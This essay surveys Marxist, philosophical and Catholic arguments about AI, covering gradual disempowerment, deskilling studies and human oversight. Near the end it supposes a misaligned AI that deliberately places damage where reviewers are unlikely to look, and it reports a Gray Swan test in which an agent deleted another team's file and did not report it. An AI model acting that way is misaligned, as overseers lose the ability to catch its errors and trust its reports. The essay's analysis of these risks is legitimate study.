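The peasant stops when he has enough clothes, but the merchant has no reason to stop. His £110 is still only a sum of money, and he has the same reason to increase it as he had to increase the £100. If he spends it on himself or locks it in a chest, it is no longer capital. Marx calls the miser a capitalist gone mad and the capitalist a rational miser, because both want endless wealth but only the capitalist keeps putting his money back into trade.

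In the German text, Marx calls value an "automatic subject" as it passes from money into goods and back, growing as it does so, while its owners change. He calls the capitalist "capital personified". The argument requires only that owners reinvest wherever the return is highest and that competition drives out those who don't, even though Marx's wording makes it sound as if money had a will. A mill owner who gives up profit to shorten the working day may lose his customers to a competitor who doesn't, and the competitor will then have more money to build mills.

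Trade alone cannot explain where the extra £10 comes from in an economy as a whole, because one merchant's gain from overcharging is another's loss. Marx argues that it comes from labour. If a worker produces the value of a day's wage in four hours and works for ten, the employer keeps the value of the other six. Most economists now reject this theory of value, but the argument about competition does not depend on it, since an owner who reinvests will outgrow one who doesn't, wherever the profit comes from.

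### The worker as watchman

Marx had written about automation ten years earlier in the notebooks known as the *Grundrisse*, in a passage that later readers named *The Fragment on Machines*. He wrote that a craftsman uses a tool with his own skill, whereas in an automatic factory the skill is in the machine, and the workers are only its "conscious linkages", who watch it and prevent interruptions. He thought that most machines had come about because employers divided a job into simpler and simpler operations until a mechanism could perform them.

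Marx saw a contradiction in capitalism, because employers try to minimise the labour in each product, yet in his theory labour is the source of their profit. He expected this contradiction to bring the system down. The first great Marxist text on automation is therefore hopeful. In it, Marx argues that once science and machinery produced most wealth, the workers could take over the machines and everyone would have more free time.

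Marx's "Fragment on Machines" is a few pages of rough notes. Many readers have built on its phrase "general intellect", meaning a society's shared knowledge, which machines put to work. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the English words to British campaigns for mass education in the 1820s. *Marx against Marx* argues that the passage is mainly about fixed capital, such as machinery, and does not fit the rest of Marx's thought. The notes assume that a human watchman always remains beside the machine. That assumption matters for AI, though the notes should not be treated as a forecast of it.

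### Is AI a new danger or an old one?

*Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2026) places AI in a long history of automating knowledge that goes back at least to the industrial revolution. Pasquinelli wants to combine theories of value with the labour theory of automation he developed in his book *The Eye of the Master* (2023). Theories of value explain why firms automate but usually explain little about how the machines work. The labour theory traces a machine's design to the way people had already divided the work. Charles Babbage, for instance, planned his calculating engines after French officials had split the making of mathematical tables into steps so simple that most of the staff only had to add and subtract. Machines are still being based on how people already work, as when a camera recorded Shoba Kirubakaran's hands in Karur.

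In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider an AI that could do any work a person can. Marx held that machines pass on value but only human labour creates it. The three argue that such an AI, unlike earlier machines, might qualify as labour on Marx's own terms. Capital could then go on growing without people, which would remove both its need for workers and the contradiction that was supposed to free them.

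Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, compares present advice about AI to a 1950s American pamphlet that reduced nuclear war to a series of manageable household tasks. The difference, he writes, is that the AI catastrophe is already underway. His editors cite Lavender, a system that Israel has used to select people for bombing. Griziotti also criticises Marxists who believed in scientific laws of history, such as the inevitable collapse of capitalism, so he can't draw much hope from the *Grundrisse*. Amapola Fuentes, who translated the essay as *Cómo sobrevivir a la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), argues in her preface that AI does bring something new, because earlier platforms recorded and predicted what people did, while generative systems also produce the words and images that people respond to.

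Some Marxists are openly frightened. The essay *I Am Afraid of AI*, on the website of the journal Historical Materialism, expects AI to be a key tool in killing or gravely injuring people. In *The silent bomb*, Akrawi (2026) calls loss of control over AI systems the tip of the iceberg. Akrawi thinks the graver danger comes from private ownership and competition, which lead companies to use AI to steer the attention and behaviour of billions of people. In *The Dead Labour of Thought* (2026), a conference talk that Communis published, Alberto Toscano asks how an industry that needs so much capital, energy and water could avoid turning to the state as its guarantor. He calls the resulting alliance technofascism.

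Toscano names individuals, including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, which fits awkwardly with the idea of capital as an "automatic subject" that runs by itself. Replacing Musk with a kinder owner would change very little if capital runs by itself, but a good deal if the danger lies in the politics of particular billionaires, so the two diagnoses call for different remedies. Both can be partly true, since competition may force every owner to automate without forcing any of them to back far-right parties.

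Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, criticizes his own side. He quotes a 2025 editorial in the magazine *n+1* that dismissed AI as crude text-matching and predicted that progress would stall. That forecast has failed. Since then, he notes, AI has solved mathematical problems that were open for decades and has hacked into real companies. Villarreal thinks language models lead directly to machines as capable as people at every task. He expects these machines by 2040 and thinks their arrival will begin a new phase of class struggle with a new economic logic. Plan C's *The Gamble* also rejects the habit of dismissing extinction warnings as hype, and points to hiring freezes in the office jobs most exposed to automation.

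Pasquinelli is right about how old the motive for automating is. But earlier machines always created work for someone, even if only for a person to watch them, and an AI that could also do the watching would not necessarily create any.

### Two firms

Imagine two firms that each start with 100. One automates fully, reinvests all its profit and grows by 20% a round. The other keeps its people and grows by 5%. After *n* rounds they hold

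100 × 1.2ⁿ and 100 × 1.05ⁿ.

| Rounds | Automated firm | Firm with people | Automated firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 249 | 128 | 66% |
| 10 | 619 | 163 | 79% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 265 | 94% |

The firm that employs no one now holds 79% of this small economy, though nobody chose that outcome. The first firm only sought a better return, and the second did nothing wrong and even grew. An economist who looked at either firm alone would see a success.

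The growth rates are arbitrary, and the result depends on the gap between them lasting and on what the owners do with their money. If the automated firm's owners spent half their profit on themselves, the firm would grow by 10% a round and hold 259 after ten rounds, or 61% of the total. Owners who spend their profit therefore lose ground to those who reinvest it, as Marx's joke about the rational miser suggests.

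A government could stop the drift by taxing the automated firm's profit at 75%, which would cut its growth to 5% and keep the two firms level. But a country that imposed the tax alone might then be in the second firm's position, growing at 5% beside a neighbour that grows at 20%.

### The same picture from alignment research

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of drift to a whole civilisation. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human beings as well as they do because people influence them in two ways. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and they also influence them without trying, because the systems depend on human work. AI that is cheaper and better than people would remove this second kind of influence and weaken the first. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly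 what its owner asked.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy coffee because they earn money, and they earn money because somebody needs their work. Firms that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that insist on human oversight, partly because a firm can copy a trained AI system at will but has to train each new employee. People also stop learning a trade when they expect AI to take it over, so the skill becomes scarce before AI can do the work. In the paper's simple model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay during the transition would not prove safety.

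Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible end points. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or public payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Food might be unaffordable even while films and games are almost free.

The paper's argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always had a limit, because a sect that ruins its members eventually dies out. If machines can invent beliefs and pass them on, a belief could flourish while the people who hold it suffer. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their texts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the role after a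 few lines of prompting. The example is weak because people spread those stories for enjoyment, so it shows machines preserving a piece of culture but not yet sustaining a culture without people.

The state is a stronger case. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If machines also staffed its police and army, it would no longer depend on people who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

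Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check, because influence can run in any direction. The state can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain the state, but companies can also influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing people can use the gains to win political support for replacing more of them.

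Marxists had already described most of the economic part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues add that capitalism has been bearable for many people so far because it depended on them. They also argue that the owners of capital are threatened. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If AI systems make all the decisions, shareholders may lose power too.

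A Marxist would object in turn to the paper's use of the word "humans". The paper treats present systems as fairly well aligned with human preferences, though it makes no claim about whether they are just. The economy is less obviously aligned with Kirubakaran than with the people who buy the aprons she packs. Disempowerment probably won't reach everyone at once, and the people it reaches late will have a reason to let it continue.

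### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. In a decisive catastrophe, a very capable AI system overpowers humanity more or less all at once, as in the standard argument from misaligned goals. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as security holes and weakened institutions build up until society collapses from a shock that a healthier society would have survived. Gradual disempowerment is close to the second type but doesn't need a shock, because the decline itself can be the catastrophe.

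A risk of this kind has no single culprit to regulate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to live. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, in how society adopts AI and whether it provides for people's needs.

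*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because chip factories and power grids take years to build and need a fairly orderly society, and millions of people losing their incomes might cause unrest. That unrest could halt the process and give people time to change course, but it could also be the shock that Kasirzadeh describes.

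### Is capitalism already a misaligned machine?

In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that Silicon Valley executives are describing their own companies when they imagine a superintelligence that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. Leggett, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, similarly calls corporations machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose". Leggett adds that where the law is weak, it can oblige a company to harm people if that is in its shareholders' interest.

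Leaded petrol is a good example for the comparison. Companies began selling it in 1923, and workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year. Sales continued for decades in many countries, although cars could run without lead. Nobody wanted to poison children, but the companies wanted to sell fuel and the poisoning didn't appear in their accounts.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that fits such cases, in which being in control means being able to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. People can lose control in this sense without any machine gaining it, and they often did so long before AI. Parents who wanted to raise healthy children beside a busy road had lost some control over whether they could, though no other agent had taken it from them.

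But leaded petrol also shows that companies have weaknesses that the superintelligent machine in Bostrom's argument would not have. Scientists measured the lead, some governments banned leaded petrol, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. A company's owners can replace its managers, a court can dissolve it, and its staff can leak documents or resign. It needs customers, and its directors breathe the same air as everyone else. It also cannot think much faster than the people who work for it.

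So capitalism has been at most partly corrected, and the corrections took a long time. They also relied on the kinds of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode. If a company has no employees, for example, there is nobody to leak its documents or stop production by striking.

### Growth without human buyers

The usual objection to predictions of full automation is that companies would ruin themselves, because people without wages can't buy anything. Marxists argued about this more than a century ago. In 1905, the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky claimed that capitalism could keep growing even if machines replaced every worker but one, because firms could go on making machines for one another. Rosa Luxemburg thought it absurd that capitalists would build machines just to build more machines, and argued that capitalism needed buyers from outside the system.

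The arithmetic supports Tugan-Baranovsky. Suppose automated firms own 100 machines, and each year every 100 machines build 30 new ones while 10 wear out. The stock grows to 120 and then to 144, the same 20% growth as the automated firm in the earlier example, without the firms making any consumer goods. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a future version, a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and so have no commercial reason to protect human beings.

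Luxemburg's question about motive remains, however. Under present law every company ultimately belongs to people or to institutions that people run, and most shareholders want to spend their money at some point. Growth with no human buyers would require owners who never spend their gains, or who have lost the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. In a milder outcome, which needs neither kind of owner, a few thousand rich households could provide all the human demand, and the economy could grow while everyone else dropped out of it.

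### Would a planned economy escape?

Marx insisted that a machine is not capital by nature. It remains just as useful when nobody runs it for profit. If the danger comes from competition between owners, public ownership should remove it, as it would in the two-firm example. A planner could order both firms to keep their staff, or let the first automate and share out the proceeds.

The Soviet record suggests that planners can create the same problem with a target other than profit. After the Second World War, Soviet whaling fleets secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. The fleets had to meet production targets, which rose with past catches, and crews threw away much of what they killed because the country had little use for it. Although no one made a profit, the target played the same role as ΔM, and officials who missed it lost their bonuses or their posts.

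A planned economy would also face pressure to automate from rival states, unless the plan covered the whole world. States that compete for military power have the same reason to automate as firms that compete for customers, which is partly why Severino expected technique to outlast capitalism.

Even a world plan would leave what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. If the state owns the AI systems and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Economic influence moves to whoever runs the government instead of returning to the people. Norway offers some reassurance because it has drawn great wealth from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work, pay its taxes and serve in its army.

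Griziotti would rather build small alternatives, such as data cooperatives and communications networks that local people run. His editors call these experiments fragile and partial. They could give people some independence from the large companies, but they resemble the firm that grows at 5% and would need protection from the one that grows at 20%.

Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own or decide, and regular measurement of human influence, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They expect most limits to be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule forbids, the more firms will gain by getting around it. They say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

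### When the owners lose too

Marxist accounts of AI usually assume that somebody benefits. In Akrawi's account, monopolies gain influence, and in Toscano's, billionaires gain a state that serves them. Under the argument from misaligned goals, it is possible that nobody benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a misaligned system, if it was superior enough, could disempower humanity while losing little itself. Its owners would have no special protection, because their shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce ownership.

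Such a system could also appear under socialism. A workers' council that took over an AI laboratory would inherit whatever goals training had produced and would be just as uncertain what they were. Akrawi calls loss of control the tip of the iceberg and ranks it below the danger from ownership, but fair ownership would not protect anyone from a machine that nobody can control.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, object that talk of extinction suits the industry. They write that either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter, so the risk threatens no business model today. This is true of a company that funds some safety research and carries on, but, like Mulet-Marquis's similar charge, it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the halt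 they propose would put such a company out of business.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also take the Marxist worry seriously. If researchers make a very powerful system obey, the few people who command it could dominate everyone else. Many present alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, so solving misalignment could make the problem of who owns AI much worse.

Marx's theory still helps to explain why owners would build a machine that kills them along with everyone else. Each owner can understand the danger and still order the next data centre, because rivals would carry on regardless.

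## Abilities lost to automation: Simondon, Stiegler and Alombert

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) thought that bankers understood machines as little as factory workers did, and that this ignorance harmed them both. Marx's capitalists, by contrast, understand what they are doing. Bernard Stiegler and Anne Alombert have since used Simondon's idea to argue that tools can ruin people while doing exactly what those people want. If they are right, an AI system that obeys perfectly could do more damage than one that works poorly.

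### The conductor and the greenhouse flower

In *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* ("On the mode of existence of technical objects", 1958), Simondon described how factory machines took over the role of craftsmen such as the joiner, who chooses a tool, feels how the wood responds and adjusts his grip. The machine held the tools, and the worker who fed it no longer organised them or used the information that came back from the material. Marx had observed much the same change, but many Marxists expected common ownership to remedy it. Simondon disagreed, because people can own a machine without understanding how it works.

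*Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)* (Crevoisier and Widmaier, 2023) collects passages in which Simondon describes a better role for people. He thought people compete with machines only as long as they see themselves as bearers of tools. In his view, they should invent machines and make different machines work together, as a conductor does with musicians. He considered full automation a fairly low level of technical achievement, because engineers sacrifice many possible uses to get it. He thought the best machines leave some of their operation open so that they can respond to outside information, and he assumed they would need a person to interpret between them.

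That assumption is much less plausible now. Language models respond to outside information and can pass instructions to one another, so they may not need a human conductor. Simondon's warning about ignorance holds up better. He wrote that someone who merely uses a machine learns no more from it than from a book used to prop up furniture, and he wanted children to learn about feedback as they learn theorems.

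He also describes a plant raised in a greenhouse to produce only petals. It produces no seed and has lost its resistance to cold and drought, because the greenhouse now does the regulating that the plant once did for itself. Simondon was explaining what makes an object artificial, but the description also fits a person who can work only with a machine's help, and who may do excellent work until the machine fails.

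### Remedy and poison at once

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the art of writing as a remedy for poor memory. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory and recite things they don't understand. Plato's word for writing is *pharmakon*, which means both a remedy and a poison. Stiegler (1952–2020), who taught Yuk Hui, followed the philosopher Jacques Derrida in keeping both meanings, and he applied the word to every technology. Writing preserves knowledge, but anyone who uses it for that risks weakening their memory.

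Stiegler thought that people could not have built up knowledge without putting it into tools and texts. They normally also absorb knowledge from these, as an apprentice does by learning to use a tool that contains a dead craftsman's ideas. Moore (2020) describes this as a spiral in which tool and user keep refining each other. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler uses the word "proletarianisation" for what happens when the spiral breaks, so that knowledge goes into a machine and its users never have to learn it. For Marx, a proletarian is someone who owns no means of production, but Stiegler uses the word for anyone who has lost knowledge in this way, including people who are very well paid.

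Stiegler describes three stages of lost knowledge. In the nineteenth century, factory machines took over workers' knowledge of how to make things. In the twentieth, television and marketing took over people's knowledge of how to live, such as how to spend an evening or bring up a child. In the twenty-first, data systems are taking over theoretical knowledge, the ability to explain and to judge. Stiegler cites as a sign of this last stage a 2008 article in which Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, claimed that scientists with enough data no longer needed theories.

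Stiegler adds that digital signals travel about four million times faster than nerve impulses, so automated analysis can settle a matter before anyone has thought about it. But signal speed doesn't determine how long a bank takes to approve a loan, because a regulator can require a delay.

The first stage is the best documented. The second is hard to assess, because Stiegler would need to show what ordinary people knew about living in 1850 and that their great-grandchildren no longer knew it. The third is hard to apply to a whole population, because people can lose theoretical knowledge only if they once had it, and in 1900 most people in France left school by about thirteen. The claim makes more sense for people whose work requires judgment, such as doctors, engineers and central bankers.

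### What Alan Greenspan told Congress

Stiegler's favourite example is Alan Greenspan, who ran the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. On 23 October 2008, during the financial crisis, Greenspan testified before a committee of the House of Representatives. In a footnote to *The Age of Disruption*, quoted at length in a review of the book, *Author Spotlight*, Stiegler takes his replies as evidence that automated financial decisions had "proletarianized" Greenspan himself. In *For a Neganthropology*, Stiegler says Greenspan defended himself by arguing that nobody can theorise any longer in an automated financial economy.

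The official transcript from the U.S. Congress confirms part of this. Greenspan described a vast system for pricing and managing risk that mathematicians and financial experts had built with computers. He testified that it collapsed in the summer of 2007 because the data in the models generally covered only the previous two decades, a period of euphoria. He also blamed investors who had accepted credit ratings uncritically. These investors had let a system judge for them and stopped checking it, which is close to what Stiegler means.

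But Greenspan offered a theory in his opening statement, which was that banks would have held much more capital if the models had included periods of stress. He didn't claim that theory had become impossible. He was also shocked that lenders' self-interest had failed to protect their own shareholders, and under questioning he admitted to a flaw in his view of how markets work. He had believed a wrong theory for forty years, but he had not lost the ability to theorise. The investors who relied on a rating when they bought mortgage securities are a better example of proletarianisation.

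### Language models and collective memory

Anne Alombert, who teaches philosophy at the University of Paris 8, applies Stiegler's account to language models. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* ("Can artificial intelligence be collective?", 2025), she argues that writing took over part of memory and that chatbots are now taking over expression. Someone who writes a letter has to draw on their own experience and imagine how the reader will take it. No two people have the same experiences or desires, so each writes differently. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the letter exercises neither memory nor imagination. In *Pharmacologie de l' « intelligence artificielle »* (2025), she calls this the proletarianisation of expression.

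Alombert thinks the loss extends to a society's shared memory. Sciences, arts and cuisines change when someone interprets the past in an unusual way and others eventually follow. A language model computes likely sequences of words from past texts, so it favours what is already common. As the internet fills with its output, that output becomes training material for later models, which strengthens the tendency.

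A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writers end a certain sentence in three ways, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a model exaggerates the differences by squaring each share *p* and rescaling:

new *pᵢ* = *pᵢ*² / Σ *pⱼ*².

The shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If a second model learns only from the first one's output and does the same, they become 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. The rare ending has almost disappeared, although nobody objected to it. However, a model that reproduced the original shares would not change them on average, and developers can keep adding human writing to the training data.

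Alombert goes too far when she writes that algorithms systematically eliminate every seed of novelty. The model that constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres did not get them by averaging past texts. But a tool can produce something new for an expert and still make most people's work more alike. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, so each writer had a reason to accept the help, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

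In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier and Philippe Lemoine, Alombert also distrusts talk of aligning AI with human values. She accepts that alignment matters but says people would first have to agree on the values. A chatbot might match its maker's values perfectly and still encourage a lonely teenager to confide in it instead of in other people. Drug companies have to study side effects before they sell a product, and she asks why digital companies don't.

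That is a good question, and many AI safety researchers would ask it too. Alombert is less convincing when she treats the fear of powerful AI as a myth that distracts from such harms. She thinks asking whether an algorithm is intelligent is as meaningless as asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. But this, like Bonanni's objection, doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom uses the word "intelligent" in a narrower sense.

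### Tools that give something back

Alombert blames the companies that control digital technology and the purposes they design it for. Instead of asking people to give it up, she proposes tools that require users to contribute and judge. On Wikipedia, people write, dispute and correct the articles. On Tournesol, a French platform, they rate videos for reliability and importance, and an algorithm recommends videos based on those ratings instead of view counts.

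Her best example is a search tool she helped to develop. It transcribes recorded lectures automatically, so a researcher can type in a word and go straight to the moment the speaker uses it. The researcher still has to listen and interpret. A chatbot that summarised the same lecture would use similar technology but leave the researcher with less to do.

Alombert wants small models for specific tasks, a common fund that AI companies pay into for the culture they use, and a rule against chatbots that refer to themselves as "I". She also wants teachers to grade what is individual or collective in pupils' work, because she thinks machines cannot produce either. But a pupil could ask a chatbot to imitate an individual voice, so teachers would still need to watch pupils do some of the work.

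These proposals have to work in the economy that Marxists describe, where employers who automate fully tend to outgrow those who keep people involved. Wikipedia has lasted 25 years, but it doesn't need to make a profit. A company that sold a tool which made its customers think harder would have to compete with companies whose tools took less effort to use.

### Experiments on lost skill

If Stiegler is right, people who hand a task to a machine should do it worse when the machine is gone, unless they have relearned how to do the task themselves. Researchers have begun to test this.

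In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

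Chance probably doesn't explain the drop, but something other than loss of skill might. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the centres did far more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the old unaided rate. Something else seems to have changed, perhaps the patients or the workload.

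In a stronger test, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly a thousand pupils, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and the rest used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and avoided giving away the answer. The pupils then took an exam without any AI.

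| Practice with | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | baseline | baseline |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Pupils with the ordinary version often just asked for the solution, and they didn't realise they had learned less. The hints removed most of the harm. This fits Stiegler's theory better than it fits a general fear of technology, because both versions used the same underlying model and differed in whether pupils had to take the knowledge back in. But even with hints, pupils learned no more than they would have from their books, despite scoring far higher in practice.

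Adults show a similar pattern. In a study from January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers who asked it for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. Later in 2026, Grace Liu and colleagues reported randomised trials in which 1,222 people did tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. When people lost access to an AI assistant after about ten minutes, they did worse than those who had never had it, and gave up more readily.

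Alombert relies mainly on a weaker study, a 2025 preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that introduced the phrase "cognitive debt". It recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Alombert writes of cerebral atrophy, but the researchers measured electrical activity, which cannot show whether brain tissue has shrunk. Her claim about dependence rests on only nine people, who switched from writing with ChatGPT to writing alone. In the conversation with Verdier and Lemoine she concedes that the study may not be representative.

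### From one skill to a whole society

These experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few months, and each measured one kind of work. They show that people can learn less, or try less hard, when a machine does the task for them, but not whether the loss lasts. An experienced doctor might recover within weeks of working without the machine, and a programmer who failed the quiz might learn the library the next time something broke.

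The studies could also underestimate the problem, because everyone in them had learned to read, write and calculate before chatbots existed. A child who never learns to construct an argument has no earlier skill to recover, and Stiegler was mainly concerned with what one generation passes on to the next.

To test his claim about society, researchers would have to follow schools and professions for years, compare places that adopted AI early with places that adopted it late, and examine people without their machines. They could start with the OECD's survey of adult skills. Literacy stagnated or declined in most participating countries between the survey's first round, which began in 2011, and the results published in 2024. Interviewers collected most of the recent data in 2022 and 2023, before chatbots could have had much effect, so the decline has other causes. A later round could show whether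 it has accelerated, but researchers would still have to separate the effects of AI from those of smartphones and population changes.

### Writing and calculators

People have had this fear before. Plato worried about writing, and we know this only through his own writing. Parents and teachers worried about calculators. In 2003 the education researcher Aimee Ellington combined the results of 54 studies and found that calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, and that those skills improved when pupils used calculators in tests as well as lessons.

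Stiegler accepts the comparison with writing and thinks it supports the argument. He holds that Plato was right about the danger of writing, but that writing was still indispensable to knowledge. Societies kept its benefits and limited its harm by building schools, where children spend years learning to read and write for themselves. Alombert makes the same point about calculators, which children use after they have learned to count on their fingers and multiply on paper. She thinks they should likewise learn to write with a pencil before they write prompts. Verdier adds that French naval officers begin their training under sail.

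According to this reply, earlier fears failed to come true because people acted on them. That is plausible for arithmetic, but it could also excuse any failed prediction. Stiegler's followers can credit the schools if pupils write well in twenty years and blame the machines if they write badly. The Turkish experiment is valuable partly because it compared pupils with and without the safeguard, which rules out that excuse.

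There are two better reasons to think AI may differ from a calculator. Lemoine points out that writing was almost three thousand years old when Socrates criticised it, whereas hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within about three years, far faster than schools can change what they teach. Calculator users also still have to choose the sum and notice when the answer is absurd, but a language model can choose the sum, explain the answer and offer to check it.

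Some losses are harmless. Few people can recite an epic from memory or shoe a horse, and most don't miss these skills. Stiegler gives no rule for deciding which abilities a society should keep.

### Reviewers who can no longer judge

The strongest candidate is the ability to tell when a machine is wrong. Oversight, one of the four survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe, requires people who can still judge the machine's work.

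Let *e* be the share of an AI system's results that contain a serious error, and *d* the share of those errors that a human reviewer catches. The share that gets through is

*e*(1 − *d*).

Suppose the system errs 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so that 2% of outputs contain an error the reviewer missed. Some years later the system errs only 4% of the time, but the reviewer is out of practice and catches 40% of the errors. Now 2.4% of outputs contain a missed error, so the results are worse even though the system has improved.

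Further progress would solve this problem if the errors were unintentional. At an error rate of 1%, only 1% of the work would be wrong even if the reviewer caught nothing. But a system with a misaligned goal might deliberately do damage where its reviewer was least likely to look, and greater capability would make it better at this. Lost skill and misaligned goals are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

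Judging work can be easier than doing it. Restaurant critics don't need to be chefs, and a computer can check a formal proof that no human could have found. But someone still has to understand whether the proven theorem is the one they wanted, and few kinds of work outside mathematics have such a checker. When an AI agent in one of Gray Swan's tests deleted another team's file and finished without reporting it, a person would have had to know what belonged in the shared store to notice.

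Automation may also weaken people's judgement before it weakens their ability to carry out a task. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the assisted programmers fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code. For a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Most could still handle the aircraft by hand, but many had trouble tracking their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

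Hospitals, airlines and software companies could have their staff do part of the work unaided, to stay in practice. In most colonoscopy trials, however, doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it. Doctors who worked unaided to remain able to check the AI would therefore miss growths in some patients that they would have found with it.

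## Humanity lost while humans survive: Catholic, German and Russian arguments

Some Catholic, German and Russian writers fear that people will go on living, perhaps very comfortably, but will no longer be what human beings are or ought to be. This would be a deeper loss than a doctor getting out of practice, which can usually be reversed. These writers argue that something about being human deserves to last, that AI or technology that redesigns people can remove it, and that removing it would be a catastrophe even if nobody suffered.

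Catastrophes usually have victims, so the third step may sound strange, but people also regret losses that have none. When Ned Maddrell died in 1974, the Isle of Man lost the last native speaker of Manx. The islanders all spoke English and could say whatever they needed to, yet some cared enough about Manx to revive it.

### What the Vatican means by a person

AI researchers generally define intelligence by what a system can do. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note approved by Pope Francis, objects that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing *ratio*, which works towards a conclusion step by step, from *intellectus*, which grasps a truth directly. It attributes both to a being whose body and soul form a single nature, who learns with and through other people, and whom God made to seek truth. It gives an illness, a reconciliation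 and a sunset as examples of what a person can learn from.

The Vatican adds that even a future machine that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions. Nothing a machine does, including the mathematical proofs of 2026, could therefore count against this account. Whether a machine could be a person becomes a theological question that no test can settle.

On this view, dignity doesn't depend on ability. An unborn child or an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone, because God created people in his image. This protects people who might be considered useless in an economy of clever machines. But it also creates a problem for the three-step argument. If nothing can take away a person's dignity, AI can't either, so the catastrophe must be something other than the loss of dignity.

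The loss may lie in what people want. The note quotes a warning by the French Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos about people who learn from childhood "to desire only what machines can give". Giraud's *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* (2026) traces the Catholic criticism of machines back to Bernanos's *La France contre les robots* (1947), which called modern civilisation a conspiracy against every kind of inner life. People who wanted only what machines can give would keep their dignity and might be content, but they would have stopped wanting God and one another, which is what the Church thinks people are for. Zhao similarly fears that people will no longer need one another, though his argument doesn't rely on God.

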